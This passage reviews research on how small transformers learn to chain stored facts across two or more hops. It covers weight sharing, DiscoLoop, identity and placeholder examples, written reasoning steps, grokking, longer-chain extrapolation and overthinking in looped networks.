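In each of these tasks, a network could do well on an ordinary test with a solution that fails on the shifted test. The circuit efficiency account suggests comparing the parameter norm this narrower solution needs with the norm the broader one needs.

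| Shifted test | Narrower solution | Cheaper solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop question with an OOD second fact | Upper layers store only ID facts | Narrower | Failure |
| Comparison of OOD facts | A separate copy of the ID facts for comparisons | Broader | Success |
| New modular task | A list of the training tasks | Probably depends on the number of tasks | Success with enough tasks |
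| Sentences that separate two rules | Word-order rule | Unknown | Varies with data and seed |

The storage needed in the first two rows depends largely on where the network keeps its facts. In the two-hop task, the network needs extra storage to cover out-of-distribution facts, but in the comparison task it would need extra storage to leave them out.

The number of tasks matters because a list grows with every task, while a method for finding a and b does not. More training data helps only if it varies what the test changes. Raising φ in the two-hop task does not, because it never adds a chain whose second hop is an OOD fact.

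Grammar is the hardest case to predict. Both rules are general, so neither becomes less efficient as the number of sentences grows, and the wrong rule also fits every question example. The repeated statements favour the tree rule only indirectly, by making the network process sentences in which word order is a poor guide to structure. Efficiency may still play a part, but these studies did not measure it for each rule, and total weight size did not distinguish the networks that learned the tree rule from those that did not.

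## Changing the model or the data so that the second hop transfers

An ordinary transformer fails on Test-IO and Test-OO because it looks up the second fact in its upper layers, but training on a fact by itself stores it only in the lower layers. Researchers have tried to fix this by giving both halves of the network the same weights, presenting the missing facts in a form that reaches the upper layers, and having the network write out the bridge entity so that the second lookup starts again in the lower layers.

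### Sharing weights between layers

A looped transformer applies the same layers more than once, feeding each pass's hidden states into the next. Four layers used twice do as much calculation as eight ordinary layers, with half as many layer weights. For "Barack, wife, born in", the first pass can retrieve Michelle at the "wife" position. The second pass can then look up her birth year with the same weights that store the single fact "Michelle, born in, 1964".

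In 2024, Wang and colleagues shared weights between the first four and last four layers of their network, at φ = 12.6. The network learned to chain two OOD facts, though much later than it learned Test-II.

Sharing weights may help because it reduces the number of facts the generalising circuit has to store. The circuit needs one copy of the 40,000 atomic facts, instead of up to 78,000 stored facts without sharing. At φ = 7.2, memorising therefore requires storing nearly eight times as many facts as the generalising circuit, up from four times. Because both hops use the same weights, the network also can't keep the ID facts for the second hop and leave out the OOD ones. An ordinary transformer already uses the same weights to retrieve both facts in the comparison task, where OOD facts transfer.

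The second hop depends on the form of its input as well as on storage. The layers learn to look up facts about Michelle from her input embedding, but in the second pass they receive a hidden state from the "wife" column. The lookup works only if the layers treat that hidden state as they would the embedding.

### How long the third stage takes

Kohli and colleagues trained four-layer networks with one, two, four or eight passes on the standard graph at φ = 7.2. The network with one pass never learned to answer Test-OO correctly. Neither did an ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much calculation as the four-layer network with two passes. The looped networks first fitted the training set, then learned Test-II, and began to answer Test-OO correctly only when their accuracy on Test-II was nearly perfect.

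With four passes, Test-OO accuracy levelled off after about 2,000 epochs, compared with 7,000 for two passes. An epoch with four passes takes about twice as much computation, since each example goes through 16 layers instead of 8, but the total is still about 40% lower. Kohli and colleagues also found that the four-pass network took less wall-clock time.

These epoch counts come from curves averaged over 100 epochs. The averaging hides short drops in accuracy and can shift a rise by up to 100 epochs, which is too little to affect a comparison of 2,000 with 7,000 epochs. But the network took roughly 100 epochs to fit its training set, so the averaged curves could not show that first stage clearly.

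Kohli and colleagues also report that the four-pass network fits the training set at about 100 epochs and succeeds on Test-OO at about 10,000. The second number does not match the 2,000 above. The larger figure is probably an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the safest reading is that the third stage came after 20 to 100 times as many epochs as the first.

At this φ and batch size, 7,000 epochs is 4.3 million steps, more than twice as long as Wang and colleagues trained their standard network, so their run alone could not have ruled out an equally slow success. The standard network that Zhang and colleagues trained for about 46,000 epochs is much better evidence that the second hop does not transfer in ordinary transformers.

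Low weight decay may explain part of the delay before the third stage. Kohli and colleagues used 0.01, a tenth of the value in the 2024 experiments. At 0.01, an unused weight takes about 1,100 epochs to halve, so stronger weight decay might make the third stage come sooner.

They also propose a somewhat different reason why ordinary transformers fail. In their eight-layer network, the bridge entity of an OOD chain became readable only at layer 7 or later, too late for a second lookup. This could contribute to failure on Test-OO, but it can't explain failure on Test-IO, where the first fact is ID and the network finds the bridge entity in time.

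### Scores on the four test sets

Zhang and colleagues tested looped transformers on each kind of chain separately. They used a GPT-style and a Llama-style network, first on the usual symbols and then on sentences based on Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about real entities. Accuracy on Test-II was 99–100% in every case. The last column of the table is the product of the Test-OI and Test-IO scores, which is the Test-OO score expected if errors in the two hops were independent.

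| Network and data | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO | Expected Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97% | 97% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99% | 83% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% | 77% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 98% | 74% | 62% | 73% |

Sharing weights fixes most second-hop failures, but accuracy when both facts are OOD is lower than the separate scores suggest. This is probably because an OOD first hop produces a slightly unusual state for the bridge entity. The second pass can still retrieve a well-practised fact from that state, but it succeeds less often when the second fact is also OOD.

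Depth also affects the result. Four-layer looped networks trained unstably and reached only about 10% on Test-OO, while networks with 16 or 24 layers learned faster and scored higher than those with eight. The 84% in the table probably comes from one of the deeper networks, because Zhang and colleagues elsewhere report about 60% for eight layers.

The Wikidata scores are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues built the dataset from the 100 best-connected people and all their neighbours, which gave about 15,000 entities but only 16,000 facts. Most chains therefore probably pass through a small number of bridge entities. They limited any one answer to 20% of the chains for each pair of relations, so a network that ignored the first entity could still score up to about 20%, compared with 0.5% on the random graph. They also give no score for an ordinary transformer on this text, so it is unclear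 how much of the 66% comes from sharing weights.

Looped training took 87 hours, compared with 263 for the standard run. Nearly all of the time saved comes from stopping after 1.2 million steps instead of 3.5 million, since each step took about the same time. Sharing weights between layers halves the number of layer weights to store but does not reduce the computation per step.

### What the second pass receives

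If looping works by reusing the first lookup, the state for Michelle at the end of the first pass should resemble Michelle as an input token. Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity in eight-layer networks. They compared the state after layer 4 with the input embedding, and the state after layer 5 with the state that the same token has after layer 1 in a single-fact question. In a looped network, layers 1 and 5 have the same weights.

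| Comparison | Standard | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity: layer 4 and input embedding | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Bridge entity: layer 5 and layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Second relation: layer 4 and input embedding | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Second relation: layer 5 and layer 1 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

Three of the four similarities are much higher in the looped network. The exception is the second relation after layer 4, which is less like its embedding than in the standard network. The two states agree closely one layer later, so most of the difference apparently does not affect the shared layer's output. A low similarity to the embedding therefore does not always mean that the next pass will fail.

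The same pattern appeared for training questions and for Test-IO, so the network treats the second hop of an OOD chain much like the corresponding single fact. However, these measurements are correlational, and a stronger test would change the similarity and check whether accuracy also changes.

### Feeding the decoded entity back

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *DiscoLoop*, on a harder version of the task. They generated two graphs, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts, that shared only their 50 relations. The network trained on all the single facts from both graphs, but every two-hop training question came from the first. No entity in the second graph was therefore ever a bridge entity in training, whereas in the standard split, Michelle may be the bridge entity in some training chains even if her birth year is an OOD fact.

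A looped transformer with two passes fitted the training set perfectly, but scored only 71.1% on new chains from the first graph and 8.3% on chains from the second. The model completed the first hop correctly on both graphs, since after one pass the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1. But the cosine similarity between the hidden state at that point and the entity's embedding was only 0.33 on the first graph and 0.27 on the second.

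These two findings are compatible because the logit lens only compares scores for different words. A state can score higher for Michelle than for anyone else and still contain a lot that has nothing to do with her, all of which is passed to the second pass. Zhang and colleagues' looped network had a similarity of 0.68 and did far better on OOD facts, which fits this explanation, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

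Fu and colleagues then edited the state between the two passes, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × normalised embedding of the top decoded token

They made this change only in the r1 column. At α = 0.1, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and at α ≈ 0.5, accuracy on both graphs approached 100%. The network therefore already had the facts and could look them up, and its low accuracy on the second graph came from the form of the bridge entity. This is much stronger evidence for the mismatch than the similarities alone.

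DiscoLoop builds a similar correction into the network. After each pass except the last, it calculates

next input = h + g × norm( Σ p_v(h) · e_v )

Here h is the hidden state, p_v(h) is the logit lens probability of token v, e_v is that token's embedding, and g is a gate that sets the strength of the correction. When Michelle has all the probability, the sum is her embedding. When the probability is spread over several tokens, the sum is a weighted mixture of their embeddings. The calculation applies to every column, so it doesn't require knowing in advance where the bridge entity will appear. The gate can be fixed or learned, and learning it adds one weight per hidden dimension plus an offset.

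With the gate fixed at 1, DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on both graphs, passing 80% soon after epoch 500. Plain looping stayed near 70% on the first graph and below 10% on the second through 3,000 epochs. An ordinary transformer with twice as many layer weights scored under 20% on the first and about zero on the second.

Plain looping might have improved with more training. The two-pass network from Kohli and colleagues needed 7,000 epochs on an easier split. The training set here also had a φ of only 2, and ordinary transformers generalise poorly to new ID chains at that ratio too. The experiment is good evidence that DiscoLoop learns faster, but it doesn't show how well plain looping could eventually perform.

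The training curves also show the switch from memorising to two-step reasoning. Fu and colleagues read the network's answers to training questions after a single pass. Early in training, these answers were all correct. One pass is meant to complete only one lookup, so the network must have memorised the answers. Later, single-pass accuracy collapsed just as accuracy on new chains rose. The collapse was earlier and sharper with DiscoLoop.

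The results were similar when the questions were English sentences. DiscoLoop reached about 95% on the second graph, both for "Finley's teacher's wife is" and for "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?", which gives the relations in reverse order. Plain looping reached about 90% on the first graph but failed on the second, especially when the relations were reversed.

Fu and colleagues also pretrained language models with 440 million weights on ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 across seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping. The gain is small, and these benchmarks do not isolate two-hop recall.

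### Training on identity examples

The training data can also encourage a network to represent an entity the same way whether it is an input or an intermediate result. Lin and colleagues' proposed identity bridge does this by adding one example per bridge entity, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle".

In their task, unlike in the standard graph, first entities, bridge entities and answers come from three separate sets, and the training data normally contain no two-hop questions. For example, the network learns that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and then has to answer when Barack's wife was born without having seen any examples of chaining.

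Lin and colleagues first checked whether an ordinary GPT-2-style network connects the two facts. They took the hidden state from the end of "Barack, wife" and inserted it in place of "Michelle" in "Michelle, born in". Without identity examples, the network failed completely on OOD chains. Its training had not required the hidden state that predicts "Michelle" to match the representation of "Michelle" as an input.

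With identity examples, accuracy was close to 100% when each first entity led to only one possible answer, and it fell steadily as the number of possible answers rose to nine. Networks in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma showed the same decline. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the share left intact, so the method apparently needs an example for each bridge entity and does not teach a general rule about identity.

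The shortcut described earlier, a direct link from Barack to 1964, gives little help in choosing among nine possible answers, which is consistent with the drop in accuracy. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the loss. They also brought the state for "Barack, wife" closer to the state for "Michelle", so these networks may be doing something closer to two separate lookups.

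*Feature Resemblance* (2026) reports a more positive result for identity examples. It proves that, in a simplified model, two-hop reasoning requires them, because without them the representations of the first entity and the bridge entity stay nearly unrelated. The proof applies to training without two-hop questions. Looped networks trained on ordinary ID chains pass Test-OO without identity examples, so the examples are not necessary in general.

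Identity examples may not be sufficient either. When Venuto and Venuto trained a network on identity examples and single facts from the standard kind of graph, but again no two-hop questions, it did not learn to chain facts. A fairer test of whether identity examples can fix the second hop would add them to the usual two-hop training set, which already pushes the network to learn a second lookup.

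### Showing single facts in the second position

Venuto and Venuto found a change to the data that did make the second hop transfer in an ordinary eight-layer transformer. They showed the model each single-hop fact both in the usual form, "Michelle, born in", and with a meaningless placeholder in front, "blank, Michelle, born in". The added examples each contain only one fact, but the placeholder moves "born in" to the position it occupies as the second relation of a two-hop question, and Michelle to the position where the hidden state representing her would form.

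On a graph with 200 entities, 20 relations and φ = 12.6, the network eventually reached full accuracy on chains of two OOD facts. Without the added examples, its accuracy stayed near zero.

Three experiments narrowed down the cause:

- When only OOD facts appeared with the placeholder, the repair failed.
- When all ID facts but only some OOD facts did, it worked partially.
- When the training set contained no two-hop questions, the network failed on ID chains as well.

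The layer explanation suggests why the ID facts matter. The network already has a second copy of each ID fact in its upper layers, learned from two-hop questions. It can answer the placeholder version by carrying Michelle up to those layers and using that copy. Once it handles the placeholder format in the upper layers, it may store OOD facts there too. If only OOD facts appear with the placeholder, nothing connects that format to the upper layers, and the network can look the facts up lower down. Patching could test this by showing which layers the network uses to answer placeholder questions.

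This method requires one additional example per fact, far fewer than the number of possible chains. But every OOD fact apparently needs its own example, since covering only some of the facts gave partial success at best and did not work at all on the graph with 2,000 entities. The main result also comes from a test of only about 200 chains.

### Adding two-hop examples for the missing facts

The most direct fix is to add training questions that use the missing fact as a second hop. Experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Johnston and colleagues both suggest that transfer depends on this exposure. Training on "Barack, wife, born in" with the answer 1964 pushes the upper layers to store Michelle's birth year. The network can then use it in other chains that lead to her, such as "Malia, mother, born in".

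The training set would need about 14,400 more questions, an increase of only 5%, for the 2,000 OOD facts to appear in the second hop as often as ID facts do at φ = 7.2.

Adding training examples that use a fact as the second hop is easy on an artificial graph, where a program can generate every chain. In practice, someone has to know which facts lack such examples and find other facts that lead to them. Adding the examples also changes what the test measures. Once a fact has appeared as a second hop, new chains that end with it resemble Test-II, so success on them no longer shows that the network can use facts it learned only in isolation.

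### Writing out the intermediate step

If the network first outputs "Michelle" in reply to "Barack, wife, born in", her name becomes an input token and the second lookup can start from the first layer.

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of eight-layer transformer on the standard graph with written reasoning steps, or chain of thought (CoT). At φ = 7.2, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on Test-II within about 4,000 training steps, whereas Wang and colleagues needed roughly 700,000 for hidden reasoning. It also learned to chain two OOD facts, and Zhang and colleagues reported its accuracy on Test-OO as nearly 100%.

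The two-hop training questions used only ID facts, so this is transfer to new facts. However, the method requires the correct bridge entity for every two-hop training question, and the network has to generate one more token for each answer.

With written steps, OOD accuracy rose sooner at lower φ, unless there were too few two-hop examples to learn the pattern. With hidden reasoning, by contrast, a higher φ makes networks generalise sooner. Yao and colleagues suggest that more examples slowed the transfer because the network must first memorise the training set, which takes longer when the set is larger. Written steps also make the extra examples less necessary, because the network does not have to build a second set of facts in its upper layers.

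Logit lens and patching experiments showed a two-stage circuit. The network first finds the bridge entity, at layer 3 for in-distribution chains and layer 5 for out-of-distribution chains, and passes it up to the output. It then uses only the entity it wrote and the second relation, not the original entity or the first relation. Since each stage is a single lookup, a two-layer network was enough to learn the task.

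Yao and colleagues also trained the two-layer network with wrong answers in some of the two-hop examples. Errors in the final answer alone had little effect when they appeared in fewer than 20% of examples. Errors in both the bridge entity and the answer did much more damage, even at 5–10%. Counting only wrong final answers would therefore understate the harm from errors in the written steps.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. It assumes that, because the ID and OOD facts are different, OOD questions contain pairs of relations that never occur together in training. But different facts can share relations. In a random split of this graph at φ = 7.2, each pair of relations occurs together in an average of about seven two-hop training questions, so nearly every pair in Test-OO also occurs in training. The theory also gives only upper bounds on the error, and a high bound for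 training without written steps does not prove that the error will be high. The circuit explains the difference better, because it shows where the second lookup begins.

Written steps and looping both use the same weights for the two lookups. A written step passes on only the embedding of the chosen token, while plain looping passes on the whole hidden state. DiscoLoop combines the two without producing any visible text.

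### Comparing the repairs

The table compares results on OOD facts. A dash means that the study gives no separate score for that test set.

| Repair | What changes | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | over 80% | near zero | near zero |
| Shared weights (Zhang and colleagues, GPT-style, symbols) | Model | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| DiscoLoop (Fu and colleagues, separate graphs) | Model | – | – | near 100% |
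| Upper layers trained on the missing facts (Zhang and colleagues) | Training procedure | – | much higher | much higher |
| Identity examples without two-hop questions (Lin and colleagues) | Data | – | – | near 100% with one possible answer, lower with more |
| Single facts with a placeholder (Venuto and Venuto, 200 entities) | Data | – | – | about 100% |
| Two-hop examples for the missing facts | Data | – | no longer a shifted test | no longer a shifted test |
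| Written-out steps (Yao and colleagues) | Data and output | – | – | near 100% |

The scores cannot be ranked against each other because the graphs, training times and definitions of OOD differ. DiscoLoop's result comes from the strictest split, in which the OOD entities never appear in two-hop training questions. The identity examples address a different problem, because those networks train without any two-hop questions.

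With shared weights or DiscoLoop, the same layers do both lookups, so training on the single fact "Michelle, born in, 1964" also trains the second hop. Writing out the steps has the same effect in an ordinary transformer, but only when the model can write the bridge entity before answering.

Adding two-hop examples for the missing facts gives the upper layers the training they lacked, but it doesn't remove the underlying limitation. The same is true of training the upper layers directly, which doesn't require complete chains. The placeholder method adds no two-hop questions, but it is closer to these methods because each OOD fact still needs an example in the second position. With any of these methods, a fact added later would probably need the same treatment before the network could use it as a second hop.

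Identity examples do not fit neatly into either group. They add no missing facts, but they encourage the model to treat an entity the same way whether it is an input or an intermediate result. This addresses the same mismatch as DiscoLoop, but an ordinary transformer still stores the second fact in its lower layers. That may be why the clearest successes come from tasks that the model can solve by linking the first entity directly to the answer.

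## Testing with new facts and longer chains

Sharing weights between layers lets a transformer use most facts in the second hop without having been trained on them there. But those facts were in the training set from the start, and no test question needed more than two of them. A network with a reusable rule for chaining facts should also be able to use facts it learns later and follow longer chains than those it was trained on.

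### Adding facts to a grokked network

He et al. trained a transformer with shared weights on the standard graph at φ = 18. It fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. By about 300,000 steps, the bridge entities of OOD chains had become readable in the middle layers, but accuracy on those chains stabilised only after more than a million steps.

They then taught the finished network 2,000 new facts. Each fact gave an existing entity a relation it hadn't had before, such as an employer for Michelle. To limit forgetting, they also included 8,000 of the old ID facts and every two-hop question that combines two of those 8,000. None of these questions uses a new fact, and there are about 32,000 of them if the old facts were a random sample.

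The network could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately. When the new fact was the second hop, it found the correct bridge entity but failed to give the answer. He and colleagues conclude that the network needs another grokking phase or many more training examples that combine the new facts with others.

The first-hop result shows that part of the circuit is reusable. This network used new facts as a first hop right away, while ordinary transformers learn to do so with OOD facts only late in training.

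The second-hop failure is more surprising, because a network with shared weights needs only one copy of each fact. The likely cause is again the mismatch between the bridge entity's hidden state and its input embedding. The original OOD facts, of which there were also 2,000, had the same problem. They were also trained only on their own, and took over a million steps to become usable. Grokking apparently did not give the network a general ability to use stored facts as second hops, since new facts have to go through the same slow process.

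*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis for facts added by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In this account, fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to output, while the second hop needs an entity it can look up. Facts stored in a form that suits the lookup combined more often than facts the model had already learned.

The second hop can also get worse with more training. When Zhang and Chen trained their networks to predict every token, accuracy on OOD chains declined late in training, and they traced this to the second hop. Removing label noise from the training signal did not prevent the decline.

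### Reaching the same circuit sooner

He and colleagues also tested whether the long wait was necessary. They added training questions that paired each OOD fact from the test chains with an ID fact, to train the network on the OOD facts in the positions they occupy in those chains. They did not add the test chains themselves, which combine two OOD facts.

This network finished in about 300,000 steps instead of over a million. Whenever it answered an OOD chain correctly, the bridge entity was readable in its middle layers, as in the network that had grokked. It also used new facts as well as the grokked network did, with the same limitations. Waiting for grokking seems to have little benefit if enough two-hop examples are available.

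However, the added questions make the OOD test resemble Test-II. The faster network reached the same result with more help. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the network learned a more general rule.

### When the circuit forms

He and colleagues conclude more broadly that grokked and non-grokked networks follow identical reasoning paths on ID questions. In their view, the path exists from early in training, and grokking only connects more of the memorised facts to it. The abstract of the version published in *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026 repeats this claim and adds that the path is easy to acquire. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, say that the generalising circuit forms during grokking.

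Part of the disagreement is about which improvement counts as grokking. Wang and colleagues mean the late improvement on Test-II, while He and colleagues mean the later improvement on OOD chains. A circuit could form during the first and gradually extend to more facts during the second.

The choice of φ probably explains much of the rest. At φ = 18, even Wang and colleagues' network generalised to new ID chains before it had finished fitting its training set. At that ratio, there is almost no period when a network has memorised its training set but still fails on new ID chains, so He and colleagues had little chance to observe one.

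The two groups also used different architectures and methods. Wang and colleagues studied mainly ordinary transformers, using both causal tracing and the logit lens, while He and colleagues studied only networks with shared weights and relied on the logit lens. Kohli and colleagues applied the logit lens to a looped transformer, which also shares weights, at φ = 7.2. While it was still memorising, it answered training questions even though the bridge entity was not reliably readable. The early path was therefore missing even in a network with shared weights examined with the logit lens, which makes φ a better explanation than architecture or method.

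The lens evidence is still too weak to justify the word "identical", because in Ye and colleagues' network the lens could decode most bridge entities before the network used them. Patching the bridge entity at several checkpoints, at both φ = 7.2 and φ = 18, would show whether the network uses the path early in training.

### Fake grokking

In another run, He and colleagues added practice questions only for OOD facts in the second hop. Accuracy on OOD chains again rose long after the network had fitted its training set, but this time the bridge entity was not readable when the network answered correctly. They call this "fake grokking". When they fine-tuned this network on new facts, it memorised them but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

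The network may still perform the first hop even though the bridge entity is missing. Ye and colleagues found that a network can keep improving on two-hop questions while losing the ability to output the bridge entity. This network may likewise represent Michelle in a form that the second hop can use but the output layer cannot decode. That would also explain why it could not use new facts. Training on a new single fact produces a state that the output layer can decode, but that state might not match the form the second hop uses.

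Whichever explanation is right, two networks scored similarly on the original OOD test but differently on facts added later. The shape and final height of a grokking curve therefore don't show whether a network can use new facts. It is unclear how common fake grokking is, because He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding questions. They limited the number because each run can take over a million steps.

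### How much data longer chains need

Even chains of three or four facts are hard for ordinary transformers to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The training set also included every individual fact, written as a sentence.

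They first trained on two-hop questions, then increased the number of questions for longer chains by fixed multiples until test accuracy passed 80%. The table gives the smallest number tried that passed 80%, and its share of all possible questions.

| Chain length | 250 entities, 10 relations | 500 entities, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| 3 hops | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
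| 4 hops | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

In the larger dataset, each extra hop required about ten times as many questions. The number of possible questions grew even faster, so the required share of them fell. These thresholds are rough, since Yao, Du and colleagues tried only a few multiples and did not look for the minimum for two hops.

They traced the need for more training data to the number of relation combinations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible sequences for two hops and 160,000 for four. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 training questions, although it still had to combine four facts.

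Four-hop questions seem to be hard because the model must discover the whole sequence of lookups from final answers alone. Lack of practice with individual facts can't explain the difficulty. The entities are arranged in five levels, and each hop moves up one level, so each step of a four-hop question uses one of 2,000 possible facts. Even 20,000 questions therefore use each fact about ten times, always at the same step as in the test.

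The effect of training order supports this. Yao, Du and colleagues used a curriculum that began with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages. This cut the number of questions needed in the larger dataset to 40,000 for three hops and 100,000 for four. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less, even with the same total number of training steps. With the curriculum, the network could learn the early lookups first and build the later ones on them.

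More training might also have reduced the need for data. Most of these runs lasted only 20,000 steps, while Wang and colleagues' network took hundreds of thousands to generalise on two-hop questions. Some of the runs that failed with fewer questions might have grokked later.

### A separate lookup for each hop

Even when an ordinary transformer learns longer chains, it does not seem to learn one step that it can repeat. In the four-hop network, patching showed that the first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones in higher layers. Ye and colleagues found a similar order in their three-hop network, with the first bridge entity at layer 5 and the second at layer 6.

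The network trained on 120,000 three-hop questions still failed on OOD facts after the first hop, which shows that it had not learned a general lookup for later hops. The five-level design used by Yao, Du and colleagues cannot test whether a network has learned one, because each fact can appear in only one position.

Yao, Du and colleagues also prove that depth must grow with the number of hops, under the assumption that attention does not depend on the starting entity. For some sets of relations, a network that answers every k-hop question needs

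L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, p the number of bits per value, d the size of the hidden states and H the number of attention heads. With 32 bits, 768 dimensions and 12 heads, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the theorem is of no use for four-hop questions in GPT-2. The patching results are much better evidence that longer chains take up more layers.

### Chains longer than those in training

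A looped transformer repeats the same layers, so it might handle a longer chain by running more loops. Kohli and colleagues tested this with a four-layer block on a graph of 200 entities and ten relations. They used a curriculum, adding the next chain length each time accuracy on held-out questions passed 95%. Each length had 15,000 training questions.

Kohli and colleagues' early dataset allowed a shortcut through the last few relations. If each relation sends every entity to a random one, chains from different starting points soon merge. With 200 entities, knowing only the last 20 relations would narrow the answer to about 18 entities on average. They fixed this by making each relation a permutation, so that no relation sends two entities to the same one. All 200 answers then remain possible, however long the chain is.

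With six loops, the network learned chains of up to 13 facts. Longer chains did not need more training questions per length, although 15,000 questions cover 75% of the possible two-hop chains and less than 1% of the four-hop ones. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped networks that did the same amount of calculation, and none could handle chains longer than those in training. Combining a curriculum with shared weights therefore seems to avoid much of the exponential growth in training data, at least on a graph with only 2,000 facts.

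Networks learn longer chains much faster once they have mastered shorter ones, which is further evidence of a reusable step. A network trained with a varying number of loops took over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four facts, but few additional training steps to extend this to 19. When a network that had learned 20-hop chains was trained only on 21-hop chains, its accuracy rose above 90% in as few as 50 training steps. If the network had to learn a separate lookup for every hop, its learning should not have sped up so much.

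Getting to 21 hops still required some training, though. Depth extrapolation, which allows none at the new length, is the stricter test. With the same number of loops as in training, the networks barely went beyond the lengths they had learned. With extra loops at test time, some went considerably further:

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain with extra loops | Longest chain with extra loops after training only up to 12 hops |
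|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| Varying, 2–8 | 22 | over 24 | 19 |

Extra loops helped only networks that had trained with more than four loops. The last column compares networks that had seen the same chain lengths. Among these, networks trained with up to eight loops handled longer chains than those trained with six, but varying the number of loops gave no advantage over a fixed eight. Varying the number mainly helped the network learn longer chains during training, which gave it a better starting point.

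### Retesting with more seeds

In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) retested two of Kohli and colleagues' networks and trained three more seeds of each kind. They counted a chain length as solved at 80% accuracy and allowed up to ten loops. Networks trained with six loops solved chains of up to 14–17 facts, depending on the seed. Networks trained with a varying number of loops solved chains of up to 24–25 facts, and 25 was the longest length tested.

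When Massoli and colleagues stopped both kinds of network after the same 13-hop stage, the networks with varying loops reached only 16–17 hops. This supports Kohli and colleagues' view that training on longer chains accounts for much of the difference. The gap between 14 and 17 hops in the six-loop row above is also no larger than the spread between seeds, so it could be due to chance.

Each extra loop usually added two or three hops, up to the number of loops used in training. That rate may be lower in networks that store more facts. In separate experiments on fictional biographies, Massoli and colleagues ran networks for eight loops and measured when stored facts became almost fully readable. This took an average of 3.9 loops with 20,000 people and 6.7 with 100,000. Training the network to answer after every loop removed this delay for single facts, but they did not try that on chains.

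### Too many loops

Kohli and colleagues found that accuracy eventually stops improving with more loops and can fall, an effect called overthinking. A network that had learned a perfect step could repeat it indefinitely without losing accuracy. The researchers measured the correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer. This lead grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Networks trained with varying numbers of loops lost their lead more slowly, and on three seeds their accuracy held up well.

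Initialisation also affects whether extra loops help. Kohli and colleagues normally initialised each loop to leave its input unchanged, which keeps training stable. With standard initial weights and five training loops, one of five seeds improved with extra loops and did not decline, one stayed stable but did not improve, and three improved to varying degrees but then got worse.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how overthinking can arise in a simplified looped transformer in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*. Its task is to decide which points in a graph are connected. Each loop triples the distance over which the network can detect a connection, so t loops cover 3^t steps. After training with K loops, the part of the output that depends on the graph is multiplied by

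q^((3^t − 1) / (3^K − 1))

where q is the value of this factor after K loops. The rest of the output treats all points as equally connected. If the training loops are too few to resolve every connection, the setting that minimises the loss has q slightly below 1. Suppose that K = 3 and q = 0.99. The factor is then 0.75 after six loops and 0.08 after eight, so a bias that hardly matters in training soon makes unconnected points look connected.

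Extra loops therefore help only within a limited range. In one experiment, a network trained with three loops on paths of four points gave perfect answers on paths of 16 points after six loops, but not after fewer or more. Training with more loops widens the range, which is consistent with Kohli and colleagues' results. The proof covers a network that has no softmax or feed-forward layers and receives the whole graph as input, so it shows one way overthinking can happen, but the cause may differ in networks that look up stored facts.

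Stopping at the right time avoids some of the damage. Kohli and colleagues halt the loops when the output probabilities have almost stopped changing and are concentrated on a few answers. Checking only for change often stopped the network too early, while it was still uncertain. Feeding the input back in at every loop, which had worked elsewhere, did not solve the problem here. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports more success on a different task, advancing a cellular automaton. A looped model with rescaled updates worked at a depth of 60 on every seed when trained on sequences of the automaton's states.

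### Whether long chains pass through every entity

Because of the earlier shortcut, accuracy alone does not show that a network follows a long chain. Massoli and colleagues therefore patched the hidden state of the released six-loop network on ten-hop questions. They found the last bridge entity that the network had clearly computed before a given loop, then replaced only the part of the hidden state that identifies this entity. The replacement came from a question with a different entity at that point but the same remaining relations.

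Patches before loops 2 to 5 changed the final answer to the one implied by the new entity in 79–97% of cases. Random changes of the same size did this in 10–21%. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by another route, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. The next one or two entities in the chain usually changed within one more loop, which fits the rate of two or three hops per loop.

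This is strong evidence that the network continues from whichever entity it has reached, regardless of how it got there, as a reusable rule requires. However, the test used only one trained network, and its ten-hop chains were within the training range of up to 13 hops. Patching chains of 14 to 17 hops would show whether the extra loops continue the same process.

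## Judging whether the findings carry over to language models

In the small-model experiments, researchers knew exactly which facts each training question combined, and they trained the networks on the same examples hundreds or thousands of times. A language model is trained on most documents about once, and usually nobody knows which facts appeared together in its training data.

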